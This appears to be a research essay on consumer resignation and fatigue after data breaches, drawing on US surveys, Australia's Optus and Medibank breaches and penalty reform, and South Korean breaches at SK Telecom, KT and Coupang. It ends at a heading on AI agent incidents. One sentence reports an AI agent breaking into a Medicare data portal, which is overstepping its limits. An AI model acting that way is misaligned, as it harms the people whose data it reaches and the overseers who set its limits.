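The 2022 survey gives a different result. 47 percent accepted the discount, and 81 percent of them were resigned, compared with 74 percent of the whole sample. The same calculation gives an acceptance rate of 51 percent among resigned people and 34 percent among the rest. Resignation may have started to affect behavior, or the new wording may have picked out a different group. Either way, accepting a discount isn't the same as failing to freeze one's credit after a breach.

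The 2022 survey is better at separating resignation from ignorance. It included 17 true-or-false statements about data and the law, and 77 percent of people got nine or fewer right. That share was about the same among resigned people as among everyone else. Resignation was more common among people with postgraduate education (84 percent) than among those with no more than a high school education (70 percent). Knowing more about how companies use data evidently doesn't make people feel more in control of it.

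One of the 17 statements was that all fifty states require companies to notify people about breaches. Only 43 percent knew this was true.

Most resigned people still thought that what companies knew about them could hurt them. People who were resigned and thought this made up 62 percent of the whole sample and more than four-fifths of the resigned.

### Privacy fatigue and security fatigue

Choi, Park and Jung (2018) tried to measure tiredness rather than resignation. In *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*, they drew on research into burnout at work to define privacy fatigue as a combination of emotional exhaustion and cynicism. They wrote questions to measure both and surveyed 324 internet users. Privacy fatigue had a stronger effect on people's privacy behavior than their concern about privacy did.

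This might explain why worried people often do nothing, since exhaustion could discourage them from acting even when worry prompts them to. Choi and colleagues describe repeated breaches as a cause of the fatigue, but they surveyed people rather than exposing them to breaches, so the result doesn't establish that. People who have neglected their privacy for years might also become cynical about it to justify themselves. Testing whether breaches cause fatigue would require measuring the same people's fatigue before and after a breach.

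*Online Privacy Fatigue* (van der Schyff, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 studies and noted a lack of research on how privacy invasions relate to burnout and resignation. It also found little agreement about what privacy fatigue is. Seventeen of the studies linked it to a loss of control, which is close to what Turow and colleagues call resignation, while others described exhaustion, cynicism or helplessness.

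"Security fatigue" comes from another source, the NIST researchers' interviews with 40 computer users about their online habits. The researchers didn't ask about fatigue, but more than half of the participants brought up something like it. NIST's *'Security Fatigue' Can Cause Computer Users to Feel Hopeless and Act Recklessly* describes people who were tired of remembering passwords and PINs and of making too many decisions about security. Someone who is tired of that effort can still be shocked by the theft of their Social Security number.

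Some interviewees did see breaches as inevitable, asking how they could protect their data when large organizations so often failed to protect theirs. But many also thought that security was the job of their bank or online store, or that they weren't important enough for anyone to attack. The last belief isn't resignation, because people who hold it don't expect to become victims.

The researchers conducted the interviews between January and March 2011, according to an article reposted on BreachExchange, a security mailing list. NIST published the results in October 2016, and the Internet Society connected them with Yahoo's announcement of a huge breach that December. The participants' weariness can't be a reaction to the breaches at Target, Home Depot, the personnel agency or Equifax, which all happened after the interviews.

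### Separating resignation from other reasons for doing nothing

A count of people who froze their credit can't reveal why the rest didn't. The possible reasons can be told apart by changing one condition at a time:

| Reason for not freezing | Change that should lead people to act |
|---|---|
| Low expected harm | Proof that their own data is at risk |
| Cost | A free freeze that takes one step |
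| Ignorance | A clear explanation of what a freeze does |
| Resignation | Evidence that a freeze stops thieves |

Congress made one of these changes by requiring all three bureaus to place and lift freezes for free, starting in September 2018. If the fees were the main obstacle, freezes should have risen sharply soon afterward. This is an imperfect test, because news reports about the new law also told people that freezes existed, and victims still had to contact three bureaus. A better test would be an experiment in which researchers randomly assign people who know that a breach has exposed their Social Security number to receive one of the changes in the table. Resigned people would ignore a free freeze if they thought it was useless, but should respond to evidence that it works.

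The evidence so far suggests that cost and ignorance keep many people from acting even though they aren't resigned. Millions of Equifax's victims filed claims when they thought they could get $125 by filling in a form, and most people in RAND's survey who were offered free help said they had accepted it. Neither fact rules out resignation about the breach itself, since someone may think their data is gone for good and still want the money.

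The clearest sign of resignation in the breach research is still the Facebook study's finding that repeat victims thought worse of the company but were no less willing to stay. That finding comes from a small group of people on a network that is hard to leave. People could not leave Equifax at all, yet most of those interviewed assumed the breach had not affected them personally, rather than despairing.

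### Resigned consumers who want a law

Draper and Turow (2019) argue in *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation* that resignation is a rational response to being watched by companies, and that routine corporate practices encourage it. They offer a theoretical argument, not a measurement. The label "privacy policy" is a practice that would fit their argument. In the 2022 survey, only 44 percent of people knew that a website with a privacy policy might still share their data without permission. People who learn what these policies allow may well conclude that reading them is futile.

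Equifax's behavior after the breach would fit the argument too. Its website told some people only that the breach "might" have affected them. The company tweeted a link to a fake version of its site, and it tried to make customers who accepted its free credit monitoring give up the right to join a class-action lawsuit. A victim who gave up at this point would have had good reason to. But the wrong link was surely a mistake, and a badly run company can make people feel helpless without meaning to.

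In an interview published by the University of Sydney, Draper pointed to work by the anthropologists Peter Benson and Stuart Kirsch, who describe cultivating resignation as a corporate strategy for discouraging collective action. Draper warned that a sense of powerlessness can discourage such action even if companies don't intend it to.

So far, resignation hasn't stopped people from wanting the government to act. In the 2022 survey, Turow and colleagues asked how urgent it was for Congress to regulate companies' use of personal information. Seventy-nine percent called it urgent, including 53 percent who called it very urgent, and only 6 percent thought it was not at all urgent. Since 74 percent were resigned, at least 53 percent of the sample were both resigned and considered regulation urgent (74 + 79 − 100 = 53).

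These positions are consistent, because a person who can't control what a credit bureau does with their data can reasonably stop trying and ask Congress to regulate the bureau instead. Telling a pollster that a law is urgent takes far less effort than campaigning for one, so the survey can't show that resigned people would put pressure on politicians. But it does show that people who do nothing as consumers may still support strict regulation.

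## Optus and Medibank, 2022: two breaches that changed the law

In late 2022 Australia's parliament tightened the law on how companies handle personal data, as most Americans in Turow's survey wanted Congress to do. It acted within weeks of two very large breaches.

The first was at Optus, the country's second-largest mobile carrier. On September 22 Optus announced that hackers had taken the data of up to 9.8 million current and former customers, in a country of about 26 million people. The data included names, birth dates and contact details. For about 2.1 million people, it also included the number of an identity document such as a driver's license or passport.

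Three weeks later, on October 13, Medibank, Australia's largest private health insurer, reported a break-in. A criminal had used stolen login details to copy information about 9.7 million current and former customers, according to Medibank (2023). For roughly 480,000 of them, the information included health claims, which can reveal a diagnosis or an operation. Medibank refused to pay a ransom, and in November the criminals began publishing the records on the dark web, including a file of people who had claimed for an abortion.

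Medibank's shares fell about 18 percent on October 26, when trading resumed after the company admitted that the criminal had had access to every customer's data. In February 2023, just before Medibank published its half-year results, the shares were still nearly 13 percent lower than before the breach, according to the news site WHTC. They rose 6.5 percent on the day of the results.

### How the new penalty works

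The government announced a bill to raise privacy penalties on October 22, nine days after Medibank's disclosure. The House of Representatives voted for it on November 9, according to JD Supra, and the Senate passed it on November 28, according to MinterEllison's *New privacy law sees tougher penalties and enforcement powers*. The law took effect on December 13, less than twelve weeks after Optus announced its breach.

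The most a court could previously order a company to pay for a serious or repeated interference with privacy was A$2.22 million. Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Legislation Amendment (Enforcement and Other Measures) Act 2022* (2022) raised this to at least A$50 million. The maximum is higher if either of these amounts is larger:

- three times what the company gained from its conduct, if the court can determine the gain
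- 30 percent of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach turnover period, if the court can't determine the gain

Adjusted turnover is roughly the Australian sales of the company and its related companies. It leaves out some categories, such as most lending, and sales between these companies. The breach turnover period is 12 months, or longer if the company's failure lasted longer.

Take an invented retailer with a steady adjusted turnover of A$1 billion a year:

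| Situation | Calculation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gain unknown, poor security lasted six months | 30% × A$1 billion | A$300 million |
| Gain unknown, poor security lasted two and a half years | 30% × A$2.5 billion | A$750 million |
| Court finds that the retailer saved A$10 million on security | 3 × A$10 million = A$30 million, so the A$50 million minimum applies | A$50 million |

The calculation can produce odd results. After two and a half years of poor security, the retailer's maximum penalty would be fifteen times higher if the court couldn't work out how much the retailer had saved than if it could.

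These maximums apply to each contravention, and a court can count every affected person as a separate one. This is why ACCAN, a consumer group for phone and internet users, wrote of "trillions at stake for Optus" in *Massive data breach finally sees day in court* (2025). Even at the old rate, 9.5 million contraventions at A$2.22 million each come to A$21 trillion, more than seven times Australia's annual output. No court would order that, so the maximum is a poor guide to what a company will pay.

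### What the courts have ordered

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the privacy regulator, did not win its first civil penalty under the Privacy Act until October 2025. Bloch, Rountree and colleagues report in *Landmark decision sets precedent for privacy enforcement* that Australian Clinical Labs, a pathology company, agreed to pay A$5.8 million plus A$400,000 in costs. The breach affected 223,000 people, so the penalty was about A$26 per person. The law firm McCullough Robertson (2025) points out that the breach happened before the higher penalties took effect.

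The new maximum won't apply to Optus or Medibank either, although their breaches prompted it. The OAIC's case against Medibank covers March 2021 to October 2022, according to ITPro's *Australian health insurance firm Medibank under fire over security blunders*. The regulator did not sue Optus until August 2025, according to Cyber Daily's *Australian Information Commissioner takes Optus to court over 2022 data breach* (2025). Neither case appears to have produced a penalty by early December 2026. At A$26 per person, each company would owe about A$250 million, although courts don't simply multiply penalties by the number of victims.

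Financial regulators have used other laws to penalize poor security. In 2026 the Federal Court ordered FIIG Securities, a bond dealer, to pay A$2.5 million, the first such penalty for a licensed financial services company, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *First ASIC Penalty For Cybersecurity Failures*. That November it ordered Bendigo and Adelaide Bank to pay A$8 million over a 2023 incident in which a hacker accessed about 257 customer accounts, according to Cedar News' *Australian watchdog secures $8M Court order against Bendigo and Adelaide, Australia Bank* (2026). That is about A$31,000 per account, so the size of a penalty can depend far more on which law a regulator uses than on the number of victims.

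Australia's parliament responded quickly, but the court cases moved slowly. By comparison, South Korea's regulator fined a mobile carrier within months of the carrier's 2025 breach.

### Medibank's customers mostly stayed

Medibank's reports make it possible to work out how the number of resident policyholders changed each quarter around the breach. According to Medibank's *Cybercrime event update*, it gained 14,600 in the three months before. Medibank's *2023 half year results* (2023) give a gain of only 1,700 for the whole half-year, so it must have lost 12,900 in the final three months. The remaining gain comes from Medibank's *2023 full year results* (2023):

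| Period | Net change in resident policyholders |
|---|---|
| July to September 2022 | +14,600 |
| October to December 2022 | −12,900 |
| January to June 2023 | +9,200 |

The loss was about 0.7 percent of Medibank's policyholders. Before the breach, however, the company had expected to grow by about 2.7 percent over the year, and it grew by only 0.6 percent. If the breach caused the whole shortfall, Medibank had about 2 percent fewer policyholders, or around 40,000, than it otherwise would have had. These are net figures, so they don't separate customers who left from potential customers who chose another insurer.

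Even 2 percent is far below the 47 percent of Australians who, according to FST Media, said in the OAIC's 2023 survey that they would close their account or stop using a service after a breach. A lack of alternatives can't explain much of this gap, because Australians can move to equivalent cover at another insurer without serving their waiting periods again. But switching would not have got their data back. Medibank had about 4 million customers at the time, so more than half of the people whose data the criminal took were former customers.

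Medibank's profit rose by 29.8 percent that year to A$511.1 million, despite A$46.4 million in costs from the breach. The company's *2026 half year results* (2026) show another A$15 million in costs more than three years after the breach, but policyholder numbers were growing at both its brands.

### What Australians told the regulator

The OAIC surveys Australians about privacy every few years. OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026) compares the answers of 1,504 adults in March 2026 with those from 2023:

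| | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had heard of a breach in Australia in the past year | 90% | 72% |
| Had learned from an organization that a breach involved their own data | 47% | 38% |
| Named data breaches among the biggest privacy risks | 74% | 82% |
| Felt in control of their data privacy | 32% | 20% |
| Thought protecting their privacy was too much effort | 28% | 39% |
| Agreed that nothing is private anymore and "we need to get used to it" | 35% | 36% |

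Awareness fell even as reported breaches rose from about 890 in 2022 to 1,205 in 2025, according to IDM's *Data Breach Notifications Hit Record Highs*. This looks like fatigue, but the OAIC warns that attention to Optus and Medibank may have inflated the 2023 awareness figure. A single breach affecting 10 million people also reaches a bigger audience than hundreds of small ones, so the fall could reflect a change in the mix of breaches.

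The rise in concern about breaches is no more conclusive. Respondents could choose several risks from a list, and every risk was chosen more often than before. Breaches rose by 8 points, while artificial intelligence rose by 26. The OAIC had also switched from an online research panel to one based on random sampling, so the 2026 respondents may simply have been more inclined to select more risks. Still, they named breaches more often than any other privacy risk, which would be unlikely if the public had habituated to them.

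There are clearer signs of resignation. Far fewer people felt in control, and more thought protecting their privacy was too much effort. Among those who had a concern about how an organization handled their data but didn't raise it, 56 percent thought raising it would make no difference. Yet the share who agreed with the most openly resigned statement, that people need to get used to having no privacy, was only slightly below the 38 percent of 2020.

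The survey gives little evidence that Australians have learned that breaches are harmless. In 2026, 77 percent of victims reported some harm, about the same as in 2023. For most this meant more scams and spam, but the share reporting financial or credit fraud rose from 11 to 16 percent.

### Why the government acted

Customers' weak reaction to a breach is poor evidence of what a government will do. A customer who leaves Medibank goes to the trouble of switching for little added protection, while a minister can raise penalties for every company at once and win credit from voters who never switched.

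Earlier breaches had not moved Australian politicians in the same way. In 2016 a contractor accidentally put online the details of about 550,000 people who had applied to give blood, including answers about risky sexual behavior, but parliament did not raise the maximum penalty in response. Between 2015 and 2019 Optus failed to protect 51,000 customers who had asked for unlisted phone numbers, according to iTnews' *Marathon OAIC investigation finds Optus breached 51,000 customers' privacy*. The OAIC announced an investigation in 2021 and reached its finding only in 2026.

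The 2022 breaches affected far more people and left many of them with the tedious job of replacing stolen identity documents. In the 2023 survey, 29 percent of breach victims said they had to replace a document such as a license or passport. Victims made up 47 percent of respondents, so this is about 14 percent of adults. Government offices issue these documents, so ministers soon publicly pressed Optus to pay for new passports. The Medibank breach then exposed health records, which victims could not replace.

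The short gap between the breaches may also have mattered. Politicians introduced the bill after the Medibank breach, although habituation should have made them react less to it than to Optus. This doesn't prove sensitization, because the attorney-general, Mark Dreyfus, had said after the Optus breach that he wanted to change the law before the end of the year. Medibank may have led him to propose higher penalties, or he may have chosen them anyway.

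Many of the amendments had appeared in a draft bill that the previous government published in 2021, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills, so the new government could move quickly. The draft proposed a maximum penalty of A$10 million, three times the gain or 10 percent of turnover, and the government could keep that structure and raise the numbers. Labor had been in office only since May, so it did not have to defend the old penalties. The opposition could hardly object to a tougher version of its own proposal, and Mondaq reported that it supported the bill.

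Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Higher penalties and other Privacy Act amendments commence* concludes that shifting public sentiment after the attacks "accelerated" the changes. That seems right, since politicians had already drafted the reform. There is no way to know whether the breaches would have led to a reform if none had been drafted.

### Did later breaches draw a weaker response?

In March 2023, three months after the new penalties took effect, the consumer lender Latitude announced a breach that exposed about 7.9 million Australian and New Zealand driver's license numbers. It exposed many more identity documents than the Optus breach, but parliament did not raise the maximum penalty again. Parliament had less left to do because it had just raised the penalty more than twentyfold, and it passed further privacy reforms in 2024. The OAIC began investigating Latitude in May 2023 and was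 still issuing statements about the breach in September 2026, according to OAIC's *Media centre*.

The response to Qantas was weaker. A 2025 breach at the airline affected about 5.12 million Australians, according to Information Age, but in July 2026 the regulator decided not to open a full investigation. Privacy commissioner Carly Kind said the evidence did not suggest that Qantas had likely broken privacy law. The thieves had taken mostly names, contact details and frequent-flyer information, and no passport or card numbers. The regulator could have made the same decision without any breach fatigue.

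By December 2026, the journalist Stark (2026), in *If data breaches are the new norm, what can you do?*, was describing breaches as something that was "just going to happen". Yet the OAIC reported receiving 73 percent more privacy complaints between July 2025 and March 2026 than in the same months a year earlier. The share of Australians who would hold the government or regulators responsible for a breach of their data also rose, from 15 percent in 2023 to 29 percent in 2026. Politicians could still react sharply, as the prime minister did in 2026 after an AI agent broke into a Medicare data portal.

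## South Korea, 2025 and 2026: what happened when leaving became free

Medibank published its customer numbers only a few times a year, and they don't show how many people left. South Korea's mobile carriers have much better figures, because the industry counts every day how many customers switch carriers and keep their phone number. Three very large South Korean companies disclosed breaches in 2025: the carriers SK Telecom in April and KT in September, and the online retailer Coupang in November. Both carriers later let customers end their contracts early without paying a fee.

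### SK Telecom: most left before the fee went

SK Telecom is South Korea's largest carrier and had about 40 percent of the market before the breach. Hackers were in its systems from August 2021 to April 2025 and copied phone numbers and the codes that identify SIM cards, according to The Korea Times' *SKT to exempt early termination fees over customer data breach*. The company found an infected server in 2022 but did not report it. The privacy regulator later counted 23.2 million affected users, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Telecom Fined Record 134.8 Billion Won* (2025).

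Customers rushed to replace their SIM cards because they feared that criminals could copy the cards, take over their phone numbers and receive the security codes that banks send by text. Switching carriers also removed the danger, because the new carrier issues a new SIM. Victims of the Equifax and Medibank breaches had no similar way to remove the danger.

In late April, more than 30,000 customers a day left SK Telecom. By June the net daily loss was down to around 10,000. Once the company had finished replacing SIM cards, it gained customers on some days, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'SKT Penalty Waiver' Sparks Weekend Overheating*. The decline resembles the fading reaction that researchers found after other breaches, but it could have happened without anyone getting used to this one, because customers with new SIM cards had less reason to leave.

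SK Telecom resisted waiving its exit fees. In May its chief executive, Ryu Young-sang, told the National Assembly that up to 2.5 million customers might leave and that the fee averaged 100,000 won (about $73). On July 4 the government found the company liable for the breach and told it to drop the fees, threatening to revoke its license if it kept refusing. SK Telecom agreed the same day. The waiver ran until July 14, and anyone who had left since April 19 could claim a refund.

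Departures then rose again. The Asia Business Daily's *Over 160,000 Leave SK Telecom During Penalty Waiver Period* gives the number who left for KT or LG Uplus, the other two main carriers, on each day except Sundays:

| July 2025 | Customers who left |
|---|---|
| Saturday 5 | 10,660 |
| Monday 7 | 17,488 |
| Tuesday 8 | 13,710 |
| Wednesday 9 | 15,980 |
| Thursday 10 | 17,376 |
| Friday 11 | 21,269 |
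| Saturday 12 | 27,931 |
| Monday 14 | 42,027 |

In total, 166,441 customers left, a quarter of them on the last day. If anger at the government's findings had been the main cause, departures should have peaked soon after July 4. A rise toward the deadline looks more like people comparing offers and putting off the switch.

By July 12, 793,187 customers had switched to the two main rivals since the news of the breach, a net loss of 576,037. By July 14, the totals had risen to 835,214 and 601,376. About 669,000 of those customers, or four-fifths, left before the waiver began. Some owed no fee because their contracts had expired, but others must have expected to pay one and left anyway. Even with the fee waived, the total was only a third of the number forecast by Ryu, who had good reason to exaggerate the damage a waiver would do.

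### KT: a smaller breach and a bigger rush

KT's breach affected far fewer people. KT installs small base stations where the signal is weak. *개인정보위, KT에 과징금 539.8억…"불법 펨토셀로 1만6647명 정보 유출"* (안, 2026) reports that a hacker copied the security certificate from a missing station to homemade equipment and used it to connect to KT's network. Nearby phones then connected through this equipment, which let the hacker intercept the codes that confirm small purchases charged to a phone bill. The regulator found that 16,647 people's data had leaked and that 368 people had lost about 240 million won in total, an average of roughly 650,000 won each.

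KT waived its exit fees from December 31, 2025 to January 13, 2026. More than 216,000 customers left in the first eleven days, about three-quarters of them for SK Telecom (Lee, 2026, *SK Telecom enjoys subscriber growth with KT's termination penalty waiver*). Digital Today reported a final total of 312,902.

Several news outlets called this about twice SK Telecom's loss during its own waiver. But KT's total includes 41,210 people who moved to budget carriers, which rent capacity on the big three's networks, and SK Telecom's total excludes such moves. KT's waiver also lasted four days longer. On the other hand, KT has fewer customers to lose, with about 16 million mobile subscribers on its network compared with about 24 million on SK Telecom's (Le Maistre, 2026, *SK Telecom claws back mobile subs as KT suffers*).

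| During the fee waiver | SK Telecom | KT |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 days | 14 days |
| Left for the other two main carriers | 166,441 | 271,692 |
| As a share of subscribers | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Share per day | 0.07% | 0.12% |
| Net loss to those two carriers | 79,171 | 179,760 |
| As a share of subscribers | 0.3% | 1.1% |

Both subscriber numbers include customers of budget carriers, so the true shares are probably a little higher. KT's customers left at about 1.7 times the daily rate of SK Telecom's when both are measured the same way.

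The comparison looks different over each whole episode. SK Telecom lost 3.5 percent of its subscribers to its main rivals between April 22 and July 14, and its most worried customers had largely left before the waiver. KT's losses between September and December are harder to establish. Digital Today cites an industry estimate that 660,000 people could claim refunds of KT's exit fees, which would be about 4 percent of KT's subscribers. But the article also gives 660,000 as the number of transfers between all carriers during the waiver, so one of the two figures may be a mistake.

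About nineteen times as many people left KT during the waiver as had their data leaked, so hardly any of those who left can have been victims. Some may have feared becoming victims too, since the hacker had stolen money as well as data. But KT had already offered every customer a free SIM card, and something else was attracting people to other carriers.

### What rivals paid people to switch

During KT's waiver, carriers and shops offered large discounts on new phones to anyone who switched. The combined discount on popular models such as the iPhone 17 exceeded 1 million won, according to The Financial News (2026). That is ten times the average exit fee that Ryu had quoted for SK Telecom. Customers may have cared less about the waived fee than about the discounted phone.

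The discounts also make it hard to compare the two waivers. A South Korean law restricting phone subsidies was due to end on July 22, 2025, eight days after SK Telecom's waiver ended, but discounts were already generous before then in at least some places. On the last day of the waiver, customers crowded into a Seoul electronics mall known for its subsidies, according to Daum's *Subsidy war heats up*. One man there who had left SK Telecom was still annoyed about how it had handled the waiver: "They just did it because the government told them to." It is difficult to say whether he switched because he was angry with the company or because he could get a cheap phone.

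In the two weeks of KT's waiver, about 660,000 people changed carrier, of whom about 347,000 were leaving other carriers. Those customers alone averaged nearly 25,000 switches a day, compared with about 15,000 for the whole market in normal times. The breach at KT gave people no reason to leave a carrier such as LG Uplus, so these figures give a rough idea of how much the discounts mattered.

In January, 121,000 people moved to KT itself from other carriers, 53 percent more than in December, according to *SK Telecom gets over 340,000 users in January amid KT fee waiver*, from The Korea Times. Similarly, 87,270 people had joined SK Telecom from its two main rivals during its own waiver, a few months after it lost control of 23 million users' data.

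The discounts alone probably don't explain how many people moved from KT to SK Telecom in January. In December, 45,000 people made that move. If the discounts had increased this by 53 percent, as they apparently did for arrivals at KT, about 69,000 would have moved in January, but 221,000 did. The other 150,000 or so probably moved because of the waiver, the breach or SK Telecom's particular offers. This estimate is rough because the breach may have kept some people from joining KT, and SK Telecom may have offered bigger discounts.

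SK Telecom let customers who had left between April 19 and July 14 return within 36 months and recover their old membership level and length of service, which affect discounts. KT could not match this offer. About 440,000 people had moved from SK Telecom to KT in that period, and any of them could now go back free of charge and with a subsidized phone. The Asia Business Daily's *"Early Termination Fee Waiver" KT Loses 310,000 Subscribers in Two Weeks* reports that industry experts thought the offer played a significant role, but there is no count of how many of the 201,562 people who moved from KT to SK Telecom were former customers returning. The same article suggests that KT also lost people because it compensated them with extra data, whereas SK Telecom had halved everyone's bill for a month.

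### Coupang: which baseline?

On November 29, 2025, Coupang, South Korea's largest online retailer, announced that someone had accessed 33.7 million customer accounts, equivalent to about two-thirds of the country's population. The culprit was a former employee, and the company had not noticed the breach for months. Coupang's paid membership, Wow, includes very fast delivery.

The number of people using Coupang each day then rose for three days to a record 17.98 million on December 1, according to The Korea Times' *Users of Coupang drop by over 1.8 million after data leak*. Many were presumably checking their accounts, changing passwords or removing payment cards. Someone who opened the app to close their account would also have counted as a user that day.

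By December 5 the number had fallen to 16.17 million, and people in the industry thought customers might be starting to leave. But the usual number before the announcement was around 16 million, so at that point Coupang had only lost the extra visitors. A real fall came later in the month, to 14.58 million. By January 17 the number was back to 16.01 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Annoyed but Too Convenient to Quit"...Coupang Users Remain Loyal*. The size of the fall depends heavily on where one starts counting:

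| Baseline | Daily users | Change by the late-December low | Change by January 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak on December 1 | 17.98 million | −19% | −11% |
| Usual level before the breach | About 16 million | −9% | 0% |

The usual level is a better baseline than the peak, because the breach itself caused the peak. Measuring from the peak would make it look as if Coupang had permanently lost a tenth of its users.

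The recovery in daily users is similarly hard to interpret. On January 15 Coupang gave affected customers vouchers worth 50,000 won, and daily users jumped to 15.99 million, but people who opened the app to collect a voucher had not necessarily forgiven the company. Only 10,000 won was for ordinary shopping and food delivery, and the rest was for travel and luxury goods. Still, the recovery continued, and Lee (2026), in *Signs of Normalization After Data Leak Incident*, reported 28.28 million weekly users in mid-March. That was only 2.8 percent below the first week after the announcement, when customers checking their accounts had raised the number.

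Spending recovered less than visits did. Estimated payments were between 120 and 180 billion won a day before the breach and between 120 and 160 billion afterward. On January 17, when the number of daily users was back to normal, payments were about 121 billion won, near the bottom of both ranges. People in their thirties and forties were spending less, while those in their twenties and younger spent about the same as before. Some customers therefore seem to have kept the app but bought less, which user counts don't show.

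#### A year later

Coupang's quarterly results count anyone who ordered at least once during the quarter as an active customer. The company had 24.7 million active customers in the third quarter of 2025, before the breach, 10 percent more than a year earlier (Coupang, 2025). It had the same number in the second quarter of 2026 (Coupang, 2026) and 25.2 million in the third, according to *쿠팡Inc, 영업손실 6423억원…화재 손실 3540억원 제외해도 적자* (구, 2026).

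Coupang had more customers than before the breach, but its annual growth had dropped from 10 to 2 percent. If it had grown by another 10 percent, it would have had about 27.2 million customers, or 2 million more. That probably overestimates how many customers Coupang lost because of the breach, since a retailer that already serves half the country can't keep growing that fast. Medibank's numbers were similar, with a modest loss compared with the previous year and a larger one compared with expected growth.

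In November 2026 Coupang's chairman, Bom Kim, told investors that Wow had more members than ever (구, 2026, *김범석 쿠팡Inc 의장 "와우 회원 역대 최대…내년 수익성 회복"*). He said a small group of customers who left after the breach had still not returned, but those who had come back were spending at least as much as before. Kim obviously wanted to reassure investors, but the figures on active customers are consistent with his account. Average quarterly spending per customer also rose, from $323 to $332.

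### The fines and the other costs

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, can fine a company up to 3 percent of its annual sales. It fined SK Telecom 134.8 billion won in August 2025, four months after the company's data breach became public. That was more than the 100 billion won it had fined Google and Meta combined in 2022, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Personal Information Commission Imposes Record 134.8 Billion Won Fine on SKT*.

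In June 2026 the regulator fined Coupang 624.7 billion won, or $409 million (Eom and Kang, 2026, *South Korea fines Coupang record $409 million for data breach*). About a third of the fine was for collecting data without consent, so only 423.6 billion won is comparable with the other fines. In July the regulator fined KT 54 billion won, according to its own announcement (PIPC, 2026).

| Company | Fine for the breach | People or accounts affected | Fine per person or account |
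|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 134.8 billion won | 23.2 million | 5,800 won |
| Coupang | 423.6 billion won | 33.7 million | 12,600 won |
| KT | 54.0 billion won | 16,647 | 3.2 million won |

KT paid more than 500 times as much per victim as SK Telecom because the regulator starts from a company's sales when it sets a fine. KT's fine was a smaller share of relevant sales, about 0.9 percent compared with SK Telecom's 1.4 percent, according to 박 (2026), in *KT 과징금 부과율 0.9%…'매우 중대한 위반' 피했다*. The regulator took into account that the KT leak was local and limited, but also that people had lost money.

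The regulator showed no sign of breach fatigue in these cases. The leak portion of Coupang's fine was three times SK Telecom's fine, which had been a record. The regulator also reported KT to the police for obstructing its investigation, and it wants the power to fine companies that destroy evidence before an investigation begins. But the fines may not stand. SK Telecom has sued to cancel its fine, according to a document from USTR, the US trade office, and Coupang has indicated it will contest the facts in court.

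The breaches cost the companies more than the fines did. When SK Telecom announced its fee waiver and a half-price month for all customers, it cut its sales forecast for the year by 800 billion won, six times the fine it later received. SK Telecom (2026) reported that its operating income fell by 41.1 percent in 2025. Stock analysts expected KT to lose about 50 billion won in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026 alone, nearly as much as its fine.

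Coupang lost money in each of the first three quarters of 2026. The Korea Times' *Coupang swings to Q3 loss on warehouse fire-related costs* (2026) attributes the third-quarter loss largely to a fire, but Coupang would have lost money even without it. Over the second and third quarters, operating profit in its main shopping business, before depreciation and some other costs, was $601 million lower than a year earlier. The fines came to about $410 million. Kim blamed supply-chain problems, warehouses built for the demand Coupang had before the breach, and marketing to win customers back. Even customers who came back cost Coupang money if they returned only after receiving vouchers and discounts.

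### Were people getting used to breaches?

Simple habituation predicts that fewer people will leave after each successive breach. One could read the three cases this way. SK Telecom lost 3.5 percent of its subscribers in the spring and summer, while Coupang, which announced its breach last, had more customers a year later. Some analysts suggested that Koreans stayed with Coupang partly because they had already been through so many breaches.

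KT's waiver is strong evidence against the idea that Koreans had simply become numb to breaches. It began a month after Coupang's announcement, when Koreans had heard about breaches at three very large companies in nine months, and KT's customers left faster than SK Telecom's had in July. They left during the same two weeks of January in which Coupang's users were coming back. With 33.7 million Coupang accounts and 16 million KT subscribers in a country of about 52 million people, many must have been customers of both. If they had been numb, they should have stayed with both companies.

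A weaker form of habituation is still possible. Even more people might have left KT, given the same discounts, if it had been the first company to have a breach. The Korean figures can't rule this out, because both the size of the discounts and the number of earlier breaches changed between the two waivers.

A lack of alternatives explains the pattern better. A KT customer could get almost the same service from SK Telecom the next day and keep the same number. Coupang's customers could also leave for free, but they would have struggled to find equally fast delivery of such a wide range of goods. Many tried competitors. The grocery service Kurly had a record 4.49 million monthly users in December, and the number of people who had joined its paid membership was up 94 percent from a year earlier. But most seem to have used these services alongside Coupang or gone back to it.

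But people also stayed with Coupang for other reasons. The vouchers gave them a reason to return, and some stayed in the hope of compensation. On social media, people advised each other to keep their accounts because leaving might make it harder to prove damages in a lawsuit. Some of the customers counted as loyal may therefore have been preparing to sue.

People don't always leave when leaving is easy. After Home Depot's data breach, customers could switch to a nearby Lowe's, but there was no measurable drop in visits. Lowe's offered them no reward comparable to those in Korea, where rival carriers offered large discounts and SK Telecom subscribers who switched also got a safe SIM card. Even in Korea, about 98 percent of KT's subscribers stayed through the two weeks in which they could leave for free.

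Nearly two-thirds of those who left KT went to SK Telecom, whose own breach had been far larger, so they were not necessarily punishing KT for poor security. The third main carrier, LG Uplus, was under investigation for allegedly concealing a breach. Some customers may have believed that SK Telecom had improved its systems since its breach. Others may have concluded that every carrier would eventually lose their data, and so chosen the cheapest phone. If so, perceived inevitability led them to switch rather than stay. SK Telecom gained about 165,000 customers during KT's waiver, more than a quarter of its own net customer loss the year before, which weakens the deterrent of losing customers after a breach.

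With better data, researchers could separate the effect of the exit fee from that of the discounts. Customers whose contracts had already expired could always leave for free, while everyone received the same offers from rivals. If the fee was what held people back, departures during the waivers should have risen much more among customers who were still under contract. For Coupang, researchers could compare districts with and without a competitor that also delivers before dawn, much like the comparison between Home Depot stores. If customers stayed mainly because they had no equivalent service, spending should have fallen more in the districts with such a competitor.

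## AI in 2026: agent incidents, opinion polls and a boycott

South Korea's carriers know every day how many customers they have lost to rivals, but comparable figures for AI companies are hard to find. The public has also had little time to develop fatigue about misbehaving AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of the known cases became public between July and October 2026, though that period includes a long run of similar disclosures and several opinion polls.

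### The incidents and when they became public

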